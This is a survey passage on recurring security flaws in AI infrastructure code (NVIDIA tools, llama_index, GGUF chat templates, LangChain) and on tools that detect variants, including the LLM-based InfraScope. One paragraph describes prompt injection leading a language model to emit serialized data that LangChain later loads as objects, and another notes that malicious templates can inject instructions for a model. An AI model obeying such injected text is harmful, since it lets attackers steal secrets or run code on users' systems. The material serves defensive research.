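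The ms-swift web page starts training through such a command, but the flaw Dong and colleagues reported there is the unsafe loading of an adapter at the end of that process. In the GPT-SoVITS web interface, they identified several places where text and file paths from users reach shell commands, which would be injection in the strict sense. GitHub's security researchers have looked for this kind of flaw in applications built with Gradio, a Python library for making web interfaces.

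The usual fix is to start the second program directly, without a shell, and give it a list of separate arguments, so that special characters remain ordinary text. LLaMA-Factory starts SGLang with such a list. InfraScope flagged that code as a possible injection flaw, but the researchers rejected the finding on review. The list prevents only shell injection, so it would not have stopped the ms-swift flaw, where the second program would still have received the malicious adapter's location and loaded the adapter.

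### Dataset and import tools that run text as code

Programs that prepare data often have to turn text into a Python value. For example, a program might need to read a list of column names from a command-line option. Python's built-in `eval` function does this in one call by evaluating the text as a Python expression. But it also runs any other code in the text, so it is dangerous if the text comes from a stranger's dataset.

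NVIDIA has published a series of code injection flaws in its tools for training models and preparing data. These are 13 of them:

| Product | Affected code | Flaws | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | Retrieval, language, and export and deployment components | 4 | 2.4.0 |
| NeMo | One script (CVE-2025-23361) and one unspecified part | 2 | 2.5.0 |
| NeMo Curator | Unspecified | 1 | 25.07 |
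| Megatron-LM | Four scripts, including one for training (CVE-2025-23348) | 4 | 0.13.1 and 0.12.3 |
| Megatron Bridge | Tutorials on merging and shuffling data | 2 | 0.2.2 |

According to *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*, a notice from the South Korean security company AhnLab, one of the four Megatron-LM scripts trains a model, one prepares data, and the other two concern question answering and classification. AhnLab also summarised the bulletin on the first four NeMo flaws, and its *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-23307)* covers Curator, which prepares training data. These notices list the fixed versions as affected too, presumably by mistake. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025), a listing of NVIDIA's 11 November announcement, covers the remaining two NeMo flaws.

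NVIDIA's public descriptions give very little help to anyone looking for similar flaws. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-23361* (2025), the company attributes the NeMo flaw to "a script" that mishandles malicious input, without naming it. NVD's *CVE-2025-23348 Detail* (2025) is slightly more specific, placing the Megatron-LM flaw in `pretrain_gpt`, a script for training a model from scratch, and mentioning malicious data created by an attacker. Neither record identifies the operation that runs the attacker's text.

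Even the type of flaw is uncertain. NVIDIA classifies the NeMo case as code injection, but Dong and colleagues classify it as command injection, in which the text goes to the shell. A maintainer checking another project would look for different function calls depending on which label they trusted. Dong and colleagues used the NeMo and Megatron-LM flaws as reference vulnerabilities, and they selected only cases with a known path from source to sink. The path has three steps in NeMo and six in Megatron-LM. NVIDIA's descriptions are too short to give these paths, so Dong and colleagues presumably worked from the repaired code or a more detailed report.

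NVIDIA gave the NeMo flaw a severity score of 7.8 because an attacker needs an ordinary account on the machine. The day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. But with tools that read datasets, an attacker may not need an account if they can get a colleague or an automated job to process a malicious file.

The Megatron Bridge flaws became public in February 2026, five months after those in Megatron-LM. MITRE's *CVE-2025-33239* (2026) concerns a tutorial on merging data, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-33240* (2026) concerns a tutorial on shuffling it. The UAE Cyber Security Council advised users to install version 0.2.2 or later. But people copy tutorial code into their own projects, as the study of flawed PHP tutorials found, and upgrading does not fix those copies.

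Dong and colleagues started from the flaws in NeMo and Megatron-LM and found similar ones in other import, conversion and dataset tools. Three of these have received CVEs. All the projects belong to NVIDIA, and teams at one company may share code, habits and staff, so these cases are only weak evidence that unrelated teams make the same mistake.

### The same delete command in many database connectors

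The framework `llama_index` can keep an application's documents in a vector store, a database that finds texts with a similar meaning by comparing lists of numbers computed from them. It has a separate connector for each vector store it supports.

Dong and colleagues show, side by side, the functions for deleting documents from two databases, Couchbase and DuckDB. Each function inserted a document's identifier, between quotation marks, into the text of a delete command. If the identifier itself contained a quotation mark, the database would treat that mark as the end of the value and the rest as part of the command. An attacker who could choose the identifier could therefore change what the command did.

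The two functions use different database libraries and word their commands differently, so a search for identical text would not match them. But in both, the source is a document identifier, the sink is a database command, and nothing between them separates the value from the command. They are therefore variants of each other, and unusually clear ones because the path from source to sink has only two steps.

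The damage depends on the database. Through the Couchbase connector and several others, an attacker could read and change data, including other users' data, according to OSV's *llama_index vulnerable to SQL Injection* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-1793. The DuckDB flaw, CVE-2025-1750, is potentially worse because an attacker could read and write files on the server and perhaps run code, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-1750 Detail*. DuckDB runs inside the application, so its commands can reach the same files as the application.

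Both flaws have a severity score of 9.8, but many applications that use these connectors may not be exploitable. Outsiders can choose the identifiers if an application takes them straight from web requests, but not if it generates its own. Because `llama_index` is a library, its maintainers cannot know which an application does.

The maintainers fixed the connectors at different times. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Llama-Index-Retrievers-Duckdb-Retriever package* (2025) describes an earlier flaw of the same type in another DuckDB component, which they fixed in version 0.4.0 of that package. The affected versions in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1750* (2025) suggest that they then fixed the DuckDB delete function in version 0.12.21 of `llama_index`. OSV reports that other connectors still had the flaw in that version, and the maintainers did not fix those until version 0.12.28.

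Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection')* lists eight affected connectors: Jaguar, Couchbase, SingleStoreDB, Lantern, Deep Lake, Nile, ClickHouse and Oracle. Each is a package with its own version number, so an operator who upgrades `llama_index` should also check the connector's version.

Dong and colleagues' count of more than 17 variants is higher, probably because one connector can contain several vulnerable functions. The security company Miggo found the problem in functions that add, delete and search for documents, and in helper functions that build parts of a query.

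The design of `llama_index` helps explain the repetition. The Couchbase and DuckDB connectors build on the same base class, a template for connectors, but each writes its own database commands. Some databases also use their own variants of SQL, the standard query language. The connectors had no shared function for building delete commands, so the maintainers could not fix the flaw in one place.

**Parameterised queries** are the standard fix. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder where the identifier belongs, and sends the identifier separately. The database determines the command's structure from the first part alone, then compares the identifier with the ones it has stored. It treats a quotation mark in the identifier as an ordinary character, so the programmer doesn't have to anticipate which characters might be dangerous.

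A placeholder can usually stand only for a value. A table or column name determines what the command does, so the program still has to put it in the command's text. Miggo reports that the `llama_index` developers used parameterised queries where the database offered them and otherwise escaped special characters (marked them as ordinary text). They also added checks on table and column names. Escaping is easier to get wrong because each database has its own rules, which the developer has to follow exactly.

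### Chat templates inside model files

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. Different models use different markers, so a publisher often supplies a chat template that puts the messages in the model's format. Many publishers write these templates for Jinja2, a Python template engine. A Jinja2 template can contain loops and conditions, and unless the program that renders it restricts it, it can also call Python functions that start other programs.

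GGUF, a popular model format, keeps the template in the same file as the weights. The template is a small program from whoever published the file, so the file may be unsafe to load even if it contains no pickle. People who avoid pickle may overlook this.

The package llama-cpp-python, which runs GGUF models, read the template from each model's file when loading it and used the template to build each prompt. GitLab explains that the package ran the template without a sandbox, so a malicious template could execute code. NVD's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), published on 14 May, links to the developers' fix.

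Almost two years later, on 20 April 2026, CERT/CC published CVE-2026-5760, the same kind of flaw in SGLang. The flaw was in its reranking function, which sorts documents by their relevance to a question. An operator first has to load a malicious GGUF file. When a reranking request arrives, SGLang runs the file's template, which contains the attacker's code. Loading the file without seeing anything unusual is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, because the code may run only much later.

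The Hacker News (2026) places the two flaws in the same class, and they also meet Dong and colleagues' definition of variants. In both, Jinja2 renders a downloaded model's template without a sandbox. There is no public evidence that SGLang's developers copied the other project's code. A developer who thinks of a template as formatting would naturally choose Jinja2's ordinary mode, which is enough to explain why both teams used it.

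The Hacker News adds that vLLM's developers dealt with the same attack surface in late 2025 (CVE-2025-61620). That flaw has a severity score of 6.5, compared with 9.7 for the llama-cpp-python flaw and 9.8 for the SGLang flaw. An attacker could probably do much less with it, so it may not strictly be a variant. Templates can also come from sources other than model files. One of Dong and colleagues' reference vulnerabilities is a template injection flaw in AutoGPT, a program for building agents.

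CERT/CC recommended that SGLang's developers switch to Jinja2's built-in sandboxed mode. The developers had not replied when CERT/CC last updated its note on 27 April. *CVE-2026-5760*, an entry from the cloud security company Wiz, lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which implies that 0.5.11 contains a fix. If so, operators who had installed 0.5.10 to fix the pickle flaws in SGLang's network connections would need to upgrade again.

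### Saved state that users or models can influence

An agent may work on a task for hours, wait for a person's approval or continue a conversation the next day. Its framework therefore saves the agent's state and restores it later. The saved data includes both the framework's own objects and text from users, documents and the model. The framework has to distinguish the objects from the text when it restores the state.

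LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, adds a reserved label to its own objects when it saves them, to distinguish them from user data. Its loading function rebuilds an object wherever it finds that label. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the saving functions failed to escape the label when it appeared in a user's data, so LangChain could later load that data as one of its own objects. The developers fixed this in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5.

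This resembles the label printer that treats an asterisk as the start of a setting, except that the harmful text may be stored for a long time before it takes effect. Checking the saved file for tampering would not help either, because LangChain itself wrote the file.

The attacker may not need to send data to LangChain directly. Positive Technologies' *Langchain · Langchain · CVE-2025-68664* warns that prompt injection could deliver the data through a language model's response. A model might follow instructions in a malicious document and produce data with the reserved label. If the application saves the response and later restores it, LangChain rebuilds an object the document's author specified. A developer could easily overlook this source because the text seems to come from the application's own model.

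Accounts of the possible damage differ. The title of Corgea's copy of the GitHub advisory, *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, mentions only the theft of secrets. Positive Technologies also considers code execution possible, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* treats it as an established consequence. LangChain's loader rebuilds LangChain objects, so the outcome presumably depends on which objects it accepts and what they do when created or used. The theft of secrets alone is serious, because applications often keep passwords and access keys where such an object could read them.

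LangChain's JavaScript version had the same flaw. Averlon's *CVE-2025-68665* describes the same failure to handle the label, fixed in versions 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 of the core package. The developers can't have copied the faulty lines unchanged from Python to JavaScript, but they repeated the format's design and the mistake in it. A search only for similar Python code would have missed the JavaScript case.

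LangGraph, the agent framework whose cache could fall back to pickle, had a related problem. It also saves checkpoints, which record an agent's progress rather than a model's weights. LangChain's saved data was meant to be safer than pickle, but its developers had to build their own way of representing objects and missed a case.

### How far a general repair exists

The fixes for shell commands and database queries come closest to being general. An operating system can accept arguments separately from a command, and most databases can accept values separately from a query. A developer who uses these features doesn't need to know what an attacker might try. Some text, such as a table name, still has to be part of the command or query itself, but restricting it to a short list of permitted choices is usually enough.

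Dataset tools that only need plain data also have a good fix. Developers can replace the function that evaluates Python with a parser that accepts numbers, text and lists but cannot call functions. If a tool deliberately lets users write formulas or code, this fix doesn't work, and its developers have to restrict who can supply the formulas or code, or run them in an environment where they can do little harm.

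Chat templates are harder to secure because they need an interpreter. Jinja2's sandbox limits what a template can access, and adopting it may take only a small change. But every project that uses templates has to make that change, and the sandbox could have flaws. Even with a perfect sandbox, the template would still determine the prompt, so a malicious publisher could add instructions for the model.

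Agent frameworks have no comparable ready-made fix for saved state. Each has its own objects and often its own format, so its developers must decide how to mark objects, how to escape those marks when they appear in other people's data, and which classes the loader may rebuild. A list of approved classes limits the damage if the escaping fails, but developers often get such lists wrong, as the flaws in model loaders showed.

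Developers do not always use a known fix. Parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, were standard practice in web programming long before `llama_index` existed, but its connectors still had this flaw.

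## Finding copies and variants with code signatures and queries

When maintainers publish a patch, they reveal quite precisely what was wrong, because it lists the lines they deleted and added. Since 2012, researchers have built tools that turn a patch into a signature of the flawed code and search other programs for it. The tools differ mainly in how much a copy can change before the signature stops matching. They help little when two teams make the same mistake independently, because the programs may share no text. For those cases, a researcher can write a query that describes the flaw's source and sink.

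### One function, four versions

Suppose the library whose label printer obeys asterisks has this function in its software:

```python
def print_label(reader):
    name = reader.name
    text = name.strip()
    size = choose_size(text)
    printer.set_size(size)
    printer.send(text)
    printer.cut()
    reader.labels += 1
    save(reader)
```

The maintainers change `printer.send(text)` to `printer.send(remove_settings(text))`, so that the printer no longer receives anything it would treat as a setting. Their patch deletes one line and adds one. Four other libraries still have the flaw:

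- The first copied the function and changed only the spacing and comments.
- The second also renamed `text` to `label` throughout.
- The third kept the original names but added a line at the top that records the visit.
- The fourth wrote its own software, in which a kiosk saves names to a file and a separate program prints them at night.

Most signature tools were built for C and C++, so the Python function is only an illustration. Applying the published rules of four well-known tools by hand gives these results:

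| Version | ReDeBug | VUDDY | MVP | FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Renamed | Missed | Found | Found | Missed |
| Edited | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
| Rewritten | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

ReDeBug, the oldest of the four, compares lines. Jang, Agrawal and Brumley designed it to search an entire operating-system distribution quickly for unpatched copies. It takes a window made up of the lines a patch deletes and three unchanged lines on either side, ignores blank lines, braces and comments, and reports wherever the same sequence appears. It finds the edited copy because the new line is outside the window, but misses the renamed one because `text` appears inside the window. *A Slicing-Based Approach for Detecting and Patching Vulnerable Code Clones* (Alomari, Vendome and Gyawali, 2025) describes ReDeBug as suited mainly to renamed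 copies, but an exact comparison can find such a copy only if all the new names are outside the window.

Even a search this simple can be useful. *ReDeBug*, a shorter article by Jang, Woo and Brumley about the same tool, describes 93 software packages that were still exposed to a known flaw more than 800 days after the first patch.

VUDDY compares whole functions. It takes each function from which the patch deleted a line, removes the comments, and replaces the names of variables, data types and called functions with standard symbols. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes, and looks for the same fingerprint among the functions of the other program. VUDDY can therefore find a copy in which these names were changed, but it misses a copy with even one added line of code.

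Ignoring the names of called functions could cause false positives in AI infrastructure. When a project replaces a pickle-based function with a JSON-based one, the name of the called function may be the only thing that changes. The vulnerable and repaired versions would then have the same fingerprint, and the tool would report both.

### Telling vulnerable code from patched code

A search tool has to find copies of a flaw that have been modified, but exclude those in which a small change has fixed it. In *MVP*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues compared 34,019 pairs of functions before and after a security patch, and found that the two versions were more than 70% similar in 91.3% of the pairs. But 35.1% of the vulnerable functions found in their evaluation were less than 70% similar to the known flaw they repeated. A tool that relies on overall similarity will therefore report many repaired functions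 and miss many vulnerable ones, whatever its threshold.

Their tool, MVP, analyzes only the part of a function connected with the patch. Starting from the deleted and added lines, it collects the statements that affect them or depend on them, which together are called a slice. In the label function, the slice for the deleted line would include the two lines that produce `text`, but not the lines that cut the label or update the reader's record.

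MVP builds one signature from the vulnerable version of a function and another from the patched version. For each, it replaces the names of parameters and local variables, hashes every statement, and records which statements depend on which. It then reports any function that matches the vulnerable signature but not the patched one. Xiao and colleagues used MVP to find 97 new vulnerabilities in ten open-source systems, and 23 of the vulnerabilities received CVEs. The researchers assume that each flaw is within a single function, but many flaws in AI infrastructure span several.

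ReDeBug can also report code that is already safe. One patch added a check whose lines repeated those just above it, so the repaired function still contained the old sequence of lines.

*FIRE* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tracks how data moves through a function. Because this is slow, the tool first discards nearly all functions with three quicker filters. The first checks for 177 features, such as particular keywords, operators and memory functions. The second measures how many words and symbols two functions share. The third keeps only functions that contain every line the patch deleted and none that it added, and that resemble the vulnerable version more than the patched one. In the video software FFmpeg, these filters reduced 23,315 functions to 7,737, then 308, and finally 15.

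For the remaining functions, FIRE traces how each variable reaches a function call. It keeps the paths that occur only in the vulnerable version or only in the patched one, and reports a function if its paths are closer to the vulnerable ones than to the patched ones. It doesn't analyse guards directly, so it relies on the patch as an example of safe code.

The renamed label function would not reach this analysis, because the third filter looks for `printer.send(text)` and the function contains `printer.send(label)`. Feng and colleagues confirm that harmless changes to the deleted lines caused some of FIRE's misses. Others occurred because the tool skips functions of fewer than five lines. Many of its false alarms occurred because the fix was in another function, which FIRE did not check.

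In a test on ten C and C++ projects, FIRE found 298 of 385 known cases, a recall of 77.4%, while VUDDY found 177. Of FIRE's reports, 90.0% were correct. In the machine-learning library Turicreate, one of the ten projects, FIRE found 38 of 44 cases. The 385 cases include only those found by FIRE, VUDDY or a third tool, MOVERY. FIRE's true recall is probably lower than 77.4% because the total leaves out flaws that all three tools missed.

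### A larger comparison

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Recurring Vulnerability Detection*, tested five signature tools on a much larger collection. They took 2,088 vulnerabilities in C and C++ software and ran the tools on successive versions of popular GitHub projects. Security experts reviewed the tools' reports, then checked earlier and later versions of the same projects in case the tools had missed the flaw there. This took about 2,000 hours and produced 4,569 confirmed cases.

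Only 28% of the cases were exact copies. Another 9% differed only in their names, and the remaining 63% had changed further. For three of the tools, the table gives recall first and precision second:

| Kind of copy | VUDDY | MVP | FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85%, 67% | 52%, 74% | 61%, 65% |
| Renamed | 66%, 72% | 35%, 87% | 48%, 76% |
| Changed further | 28%, 74% | 44%, 60% | 48%, 65% |
| All | 47%, 70% | 46%, 65% | 52%, 66% |

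The best of the three tools found about half the cases, and roughly a third of its reports were wrong. FIRE did much worse than in its developers' own test, probably in part because the experts had added cases that none of the tools reported.

VUDDY's 28% detection rate for heavily changed copies is higher than its method would suggest. Some patches change several functions, and Cao and colleagues counted a case as found if the tool matched any one of those functions. When the patch changed a single function, VUDDY found none of the 1,421 heavily changed copies.

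MVP does surprisingly poorly on renamed copies, given that it is meant to ignore new names. This is probably because it replaces only parameters, local variables and text strings, while the comparison also counts a copy as renamed if its function calls or data types have new names. VUDDY ignores changes to those names too.

Cao and colleagues used these results to build a tool called AntMan. It follows data from one function to another and scores how similar two statements are, so it can match statements that aren't identical. On the same collection, its recall was 85% and its precision 84%, and it did about as well on newer vulnerabilities. It took nearly four minutes per repository on average, compared with 45 seconds for VUDDY.

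These figures mostly measure how well a tool can follow a flaw through the history of one project. Of the 4,569 cases, 3,977 (87%) were in the same project as the original flaw. Only 36 cases had two functions that shared the logic of the flaw without any direct reuse of code, and 21 of those were in a different project from the original. These 21 most closely resemble the repeated flaws in LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift.

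Adding the newer vulnerabilities gives 82 cases without direct reuse. AntMan found 73 of them, MVP 42, FIRE 29 and VUDDY none. AntMan had an advantage on the newer vulnerabilities because its own reports helped to build that part of the collection. Its 73 cases cover only 21 different vulnerabilities, since they include the same flaw in several versions of a program. Nobody knows how many independently written variants all the tools missed.

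ReDeBug was not part of this comparison, but Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*, tested it on a related task, naming every version of a program affected by a vulnerability. They used 1,128 vulnerabilities in nine C and C++ projects and counted an answer as correct only if it listed every affected version and no safe ones. ReDeBug was right for 37.0% of the vulnerabilities and VUDDY for 21.5%. None of the 12 tools reached 45%.

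ReDeBug's relative success makes sense because successive versions of a program tend to keep the same names while developers add lines around them. It would probably do less well on copies in other projects. Of the versions it flagged as affected, 90.0% actually were, which is useful to a maintainer with little time for false alarms.

### When the patch is misleading

Code that resembles a known flaw but already has the fix is common enough that detectors need to be tested on it. Researchers collected 6,827 such functions from 1,081 projects and showed that four deep-learning detectors were ineffective at distinguishing them from real vulnerabilities. A high similarity score therefore gives a maintainer a reason to look at the code but doesn't prove that it is vulnerable.

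MVP, FIRE and AntMan avoid some of these false alarms by also comparing each function with the patched version. This works only if the patch fixes the flaw. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, examined 25,113 CVEs with published patches for open-source software. Of these, 1,646 had more than one patch, and in 641 of those an earlier patch had left the flaw partly open.

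To fix a Linux flaw from 2012, developers added a check that rejected numbers above a maximum. But the program could interpret a very large number as negative, and a negative number passed the check. The developers corrected this 18 days later. A search tool that learned only from the first patch would treat the half-repaired function as safe, and might then miss the flaw in another project that had copied it.

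Incomplete fixes affected only about 2.6% of the CVEs in the study, so they don't explain most of the errors in the comparisons above. The true share is probably higher, because a patch counts as complete until somebody finds the remaining problem and the record lists a second patch. AI infrastructure has clear examples of incomplete fixes, such as the successive repairs to Keras's model loading.

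A vulnerability record may list several patches even if the first one worked. In 830 cases, the developers had to repair different branches or projects separately. Another 128 records listed changes to documentation or tests alongside the fix, and 127 included the change that had introduced the flaw. A tool that treats every linked change as a fix could derive the wrong signature from any of these records.

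Sometimes a flaw has no patch. vLLM's maintainers, for example, changed the default engine instead of repairing the old one, which left no deleted lines to search for. Maintainers of other projects that had copied the old code would have had to learn about the danger from the advisory.

### What carries over to Python

The detection rates above all come from C and C++, and there are good reasons not to expect the same rates in Python. Five of the six types of flaw that FIRE found most often were memory errors or integer overflows, which ordinary Python code largely prevents. Flaws in AI infrastructure more often depend on a particular function or setting, such as a pickle loader or `weights_only`. In Python, the function a name refers to can also change while the program runs, so a tool that only reads the code may fail to identify which function is called. AntMan has a similar difficulty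 with C++ calls that are resolved at run time.

Comparing lines, the simplest method, should carry over best to other languages because it requires little knowledge of the language. The search based on flawed tutorials, for example, did something similar with PHP. But a line-based tool designed for C may discard indentation, which determines the structure of a Python program.

Studies of other languages suggest that close code matching misses flaws there too. *RecurScan* (2024), a study of PHP web applications, notes that tools that compare graphs of a program's structure are highly sensitive to changes in those graphs and may miss many recurring flaws. *VulPA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied rules based on 34 CVEs to 26 Java applications and found 90 new vulnerabilities, whereas seven existing tools, including ReDeBug and VUDDY, found 13 between them. About 24% of VulPA's reports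 were false alarms, which is reasonable for a tool that looks for flaws in code with little resemblance to the original. However, Java is much easier to analyse than Python because its programs state the type of each variable.

### Asking a question about the code

CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis system, can find flaws without matching code against a known flawed copy. It converts a program into a database of its functions, variables and calls, and the ways data can pass between them. A researcher then writes a query that describes the sources, the sinks and any guards that make a path safe. CodeQL reports each path from a source to a sink that passes through none of these guards.

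For the label printer, the query would check whether a reader's name can reach the printer without going through `remove_settings`. The result is the same for the copied, renamed and edited functions, because the query does not depend on variable names or on the lines in between. It would also find a version split across several functions, if CodeQL can follow the calls.

The rewritten version is harder to find because the kiosk program saves the name to a file, and CodeQL may not connect that step with the second program that reads the file. The same problem could arise with ms-swift, whose web page also relies on a second program. A researcher can treat everything read from a file as a source, but then the query will also flag data from many files that no outsider can change.

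Writing a query takes more expertise than running a signature tool on a patch, but a researcher can run the same query on many projects, a practice GitHub calls multi-repository variant analysis. A reference vulnerability is still useful because it shows which source and sink to look for and gives the researcher a known case to test the query on. If the query can't find the original flaw, it is unlikely to find variants.

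GitHub's security researchers used this approach to look for flaws in applications built with Gradio, a Python library for web interfaces. A Gradio developer connects a form field to a Python function, and Gradio passes whatever the user enters to that function as an argument. A general analysis tool treats this argument like any other value, so the researchers had to describe in CodeQL how Gradio delivers user input. They could then combine this description with existing knowledge of dangerous operations, such as running a command, and run the same search on many repositories.

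They found 11 vulnerabilities. Many AI projects use Gradio for their web pages, so user input entered the applications in much the same way, and one description of Gradio's inputs was useful even for applications that otherwise had little in common. Shared components usually cause problems, but here the shared library made the flaws easier to find.

The number 11 shows that the method can find real flaws, but not how many it misses. If user input arrives through a library that the query doesn't cover, or reaches a dangerous function that the query doesn't include, CodeQL will report nothing. It can also raise a false alarm if the query doesn't recognise a guard that the project's developers wrote themselves. Someone therefore has to read each reported path and decide whether an outsider could exploit it.

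A query's results also depend on how well the researcher understands the reference vulnerability. In `llama_index`, for instance, a query for delete commands built from a document identifier would miss the same mistake in functions that add or search for documents. A query for any database command built from text would find those functions but also many harmless ones. Both queries are valid, and the number of variants a researcher reports depends partly on which one they choose.

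DNA drafts such queries from CVE records and patches, which could save researchers much of this work. Its evaluation covered 11 CVEs, too few to establish how often it would succeed on others. DNA also relies on the same public records and patches that can mislead a signature tool. If a record is as vague as NVIDIA's for NeMo, the draft would have to rely mostly on the patch. If that patch is incomplete, the query may not flag code with an inadequate guard.

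InfraScope, the system that found the unsafe loading in ms-swift, also uses CodeQL, but leaves more of the interpretation to a language model.

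## Finding variants with language models that start from a known case

Someone who has read an advisory can often recognise the same mistake in a program that shares no code with the original. Dong and colleagues built InfraScope to do this with a language model. Given one disclosed vulnerability, the system identifies what made it exploitable, then searches similar projects for places where the same conditions hold.

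### What InfraScope compares

Two teams' code may look nothing alike, so InfraScope compares descriptions of programs and flaws instead of the code itself. Dong and colleagues call such a description "semantics". For a repository `S`, it has four parts:

`Σ_R(S) = ⟨ρ(S), M(S), φ(M(S)), G_M(S)⟩`

- `ρ(S)` is a short summary of the software.
- `M(S)` is the set of its modules, which are groups of files that do one kind of job.
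- `φ(M(S))` describes each module's role, its main files and functions, and its dependencies.
- `G_M(S)` records how the modules depend on each other.

The description of a reference vulnerability `v*` in a repository `S*` has two parts:

`Σ_V(v*) = ⟨ψ(π(v*)), A(S*, π(v*))⟩`

Here `π(v*)` is the path from source to sink. `ψ` summarises the path's key features, such as the trigger, the missing guard and the trust boundary the data crosses. `A` lists the modules along the path.

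Given a known vulnerability `v*` in a repository `S*`, InfraScope looks for a vulnerability `v` in another repository `S` such that `Σ_V(v*) ~ Σ_V(v)` and `Σ_R(S) ~ Σ_R(S*)`, where `~` means that two descriptions are similar in meaning. The first condition defines a variant as a vulnerability whose path `π(v)` has the same types of source and sink as the known case and the same trigger semantics.

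The two library programs with the asterisk flaw would meet both conditions. They do the same job, so their repository descriptions are similar, and they share a trigger. One of them passes the name through a file, but this is an implementation detail.

The requirement that the repositories be similar limits the search but is not part of the definition of a variant. InfraScope would probably never inspect a very different kind of program, even if it contained a true variant. The paper gives a formula for scoring the similarity of two repositories but not of two vulnerabilities, so the language model, and eventually a person, must judge whether the trigger is the same.

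### Modelling, inspection and verification

The **modelling** stage takes the code of both repositories and the details of the reference vulnerability, including its path and a working attack, and produces the two kinds of description. A language model assigns files to roles from a fixed list, which the researchers compiled by examining 100 AI infrastructure repositories. CodeQL then identifies the calls between modules.

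The **inspection** stage receives these descriptions and returns candidates, each with a location, a suspected path and the supporting code. It searches modules that do the same job as those affected in the reference first, then the modules that call them or that they call, and then everything else. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once and could repeat dead ends in a long search, so InfraScope keeps a separate record of the files it has covered and the ideas it has rejected.

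The **verification** stage receives the candidates and the assumptions under which the reference flaw was exploitable. It returns one of four conclusions for each candidate:

- exploitable
- exploitable under particular conditions
- a risky library is present, but the project offers no way to exploit it
- not exploitable

If a candidate looks exploitable and the project is safe to set up, a coding agent also tries a test attack in an isolated container. The final report includes the relevant code and any logs from the test. This makes it easier to catch flaws that the model has invented, though a successful test doesn't settle whether the behaviour is a vulnerability.

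### The same flaw in LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift

Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with the adapter-loading flaw in LLaMA-Factory, CVE-2025-53002, and its counterpart in ms-swift. The LLaMA-Factory path has seven entries, connected by function calls, from the web page to `torch.load`.

The ms-swift path can start at the web page or another entry point for training, and it goes through a launched command. An analysis that follows only function calls would miss the rest of the path after that command. InfraScope's description of the reference flaw requires only that a user can choose the adapter, that the adapter's location reaches the unsafe loader, and that no adequate check intervenes. ms-swift also meets these three conditions.

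The two frameworks were easy to match. Their descriptions had a similarity score of 0.87, compared with an average of 0.74 across the repositories compared and 0.60 for `llama_index` and the robotics simulator IsaacLab. Their module overlap was 0.65, against an average of 0.35. These scores are more informative than the README comparison of training frameworks because they include unrelated projects. They suggest that InfraScope's best-known success came where its central assumption, that similar software contains similar flaws, was most likely to hold.

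### Results on 20 repositories

The main evaluation of InfraScope used eight reference vulnerabilities and 20 target repositories, half for agents and document retrieval and half for training and running models. The researchers chose references that had detailed public information and came from projects with similar counterparts. This is sensible for a first test, but it means the results don't show how well InfraScope would do with an arbitrary advisory.

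Dong and colleagues compared it with two other tools. Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent, which can search a repository freely. Vulnhalla, from the security company CyberArk, runs CodeQL queries and uses a language model to filter the results. The evaluation used DeepSeek-V3.2 throughout, so Claude Code was apparently running on a DeepSeek model. Its results are therefore probably weak evidence of what it would find with one of Anthropic's own models.

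| Tool | Real flaws | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 45 | 77.4% | 34.8% | 51.7 |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 44 | 39.1% | 36.2% | 384.4 |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 59 | 38.5% | 14.5% | 14.7 |

InfraScope reported 31 candidates, of which the researchers judged 24 to be real. Claude Code found one more real flaw but raised more than five times as many false alarms, so InfraScope's output would be much more useful to a maintainer who has to check every report by hand. Claude Code also used over seven times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, which largely determine the cost.

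The recall figures warrant more caution. The researchers pooled the candidates from all three tools, labelled them by hand and judged 69 to be real flaws, which gives InfraScope a recall of 24/69. As in FIRE's test, the total leaves out flaws that all the tools missed, so the true recall is probably lower, perhaps much lower.

The pool has 69 real flaws, but the three tools found at most 59 between them, even if no two found the same flaw. The paper does not explain where the other flaws, at least ten, came from. If the pool contained only what the tools reported, InfraScope's recall would be at least 40.7%. The discrepancy doesn't affect InfraScope's precision, or its comparison with Claude Code, because every tool's recall uses the same total.

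InfraScope's descriptions of the eight reference vulnerabilities were close to the researchers' own, but it was less reliable at sorting code into modules. On average, it assigned the same broad role as the human annotators 67.3% of the time and the same detailed role 51.6% of the time. For `llama_index`, the broad roles matched only 14.3% of the time. Dong and colleagues rightly point out that the boundaries between modules are often debatable. However, these roles determine where the search begins, so a questionable choice can direct much of the available effort to the wrong place.

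### Which references led to findings

Seven of the eight references led to at least one real flaw:

| Reference vulnerability | Type of flaw | Where InfraScope found similar flaws | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Factory, CVE-2025-53002 | Unsafe loading of adapters | BentoML, Megatron Bridge, ms-swift | 12 |
| AutoGPT, CVE-2025-22603 | Server-side request forgery | autogen, langflow | 6 |
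| Megatron-LM, CVE-2025-23348 | Code injection through training files | Megatron Bridge, NeMo, Model-Optimizer | 5 |
| AutoGPT, CVE-2025-1040 | Template or code injection | langflow | 3 |
| `llama_index`, CVE-2025-1793 | Database query injection | langchain-community, ragflow | 2 |
| langchain-community, CVE-2025-6984 | Unsafe parsing of XML or tool data | autogen | 2 |
| NeMo, CVE-2025-23361 | Command injection | Megatron-LM | 2 |
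| ms-agent, CVE-2026-2256 | Command injection | None | 0 |

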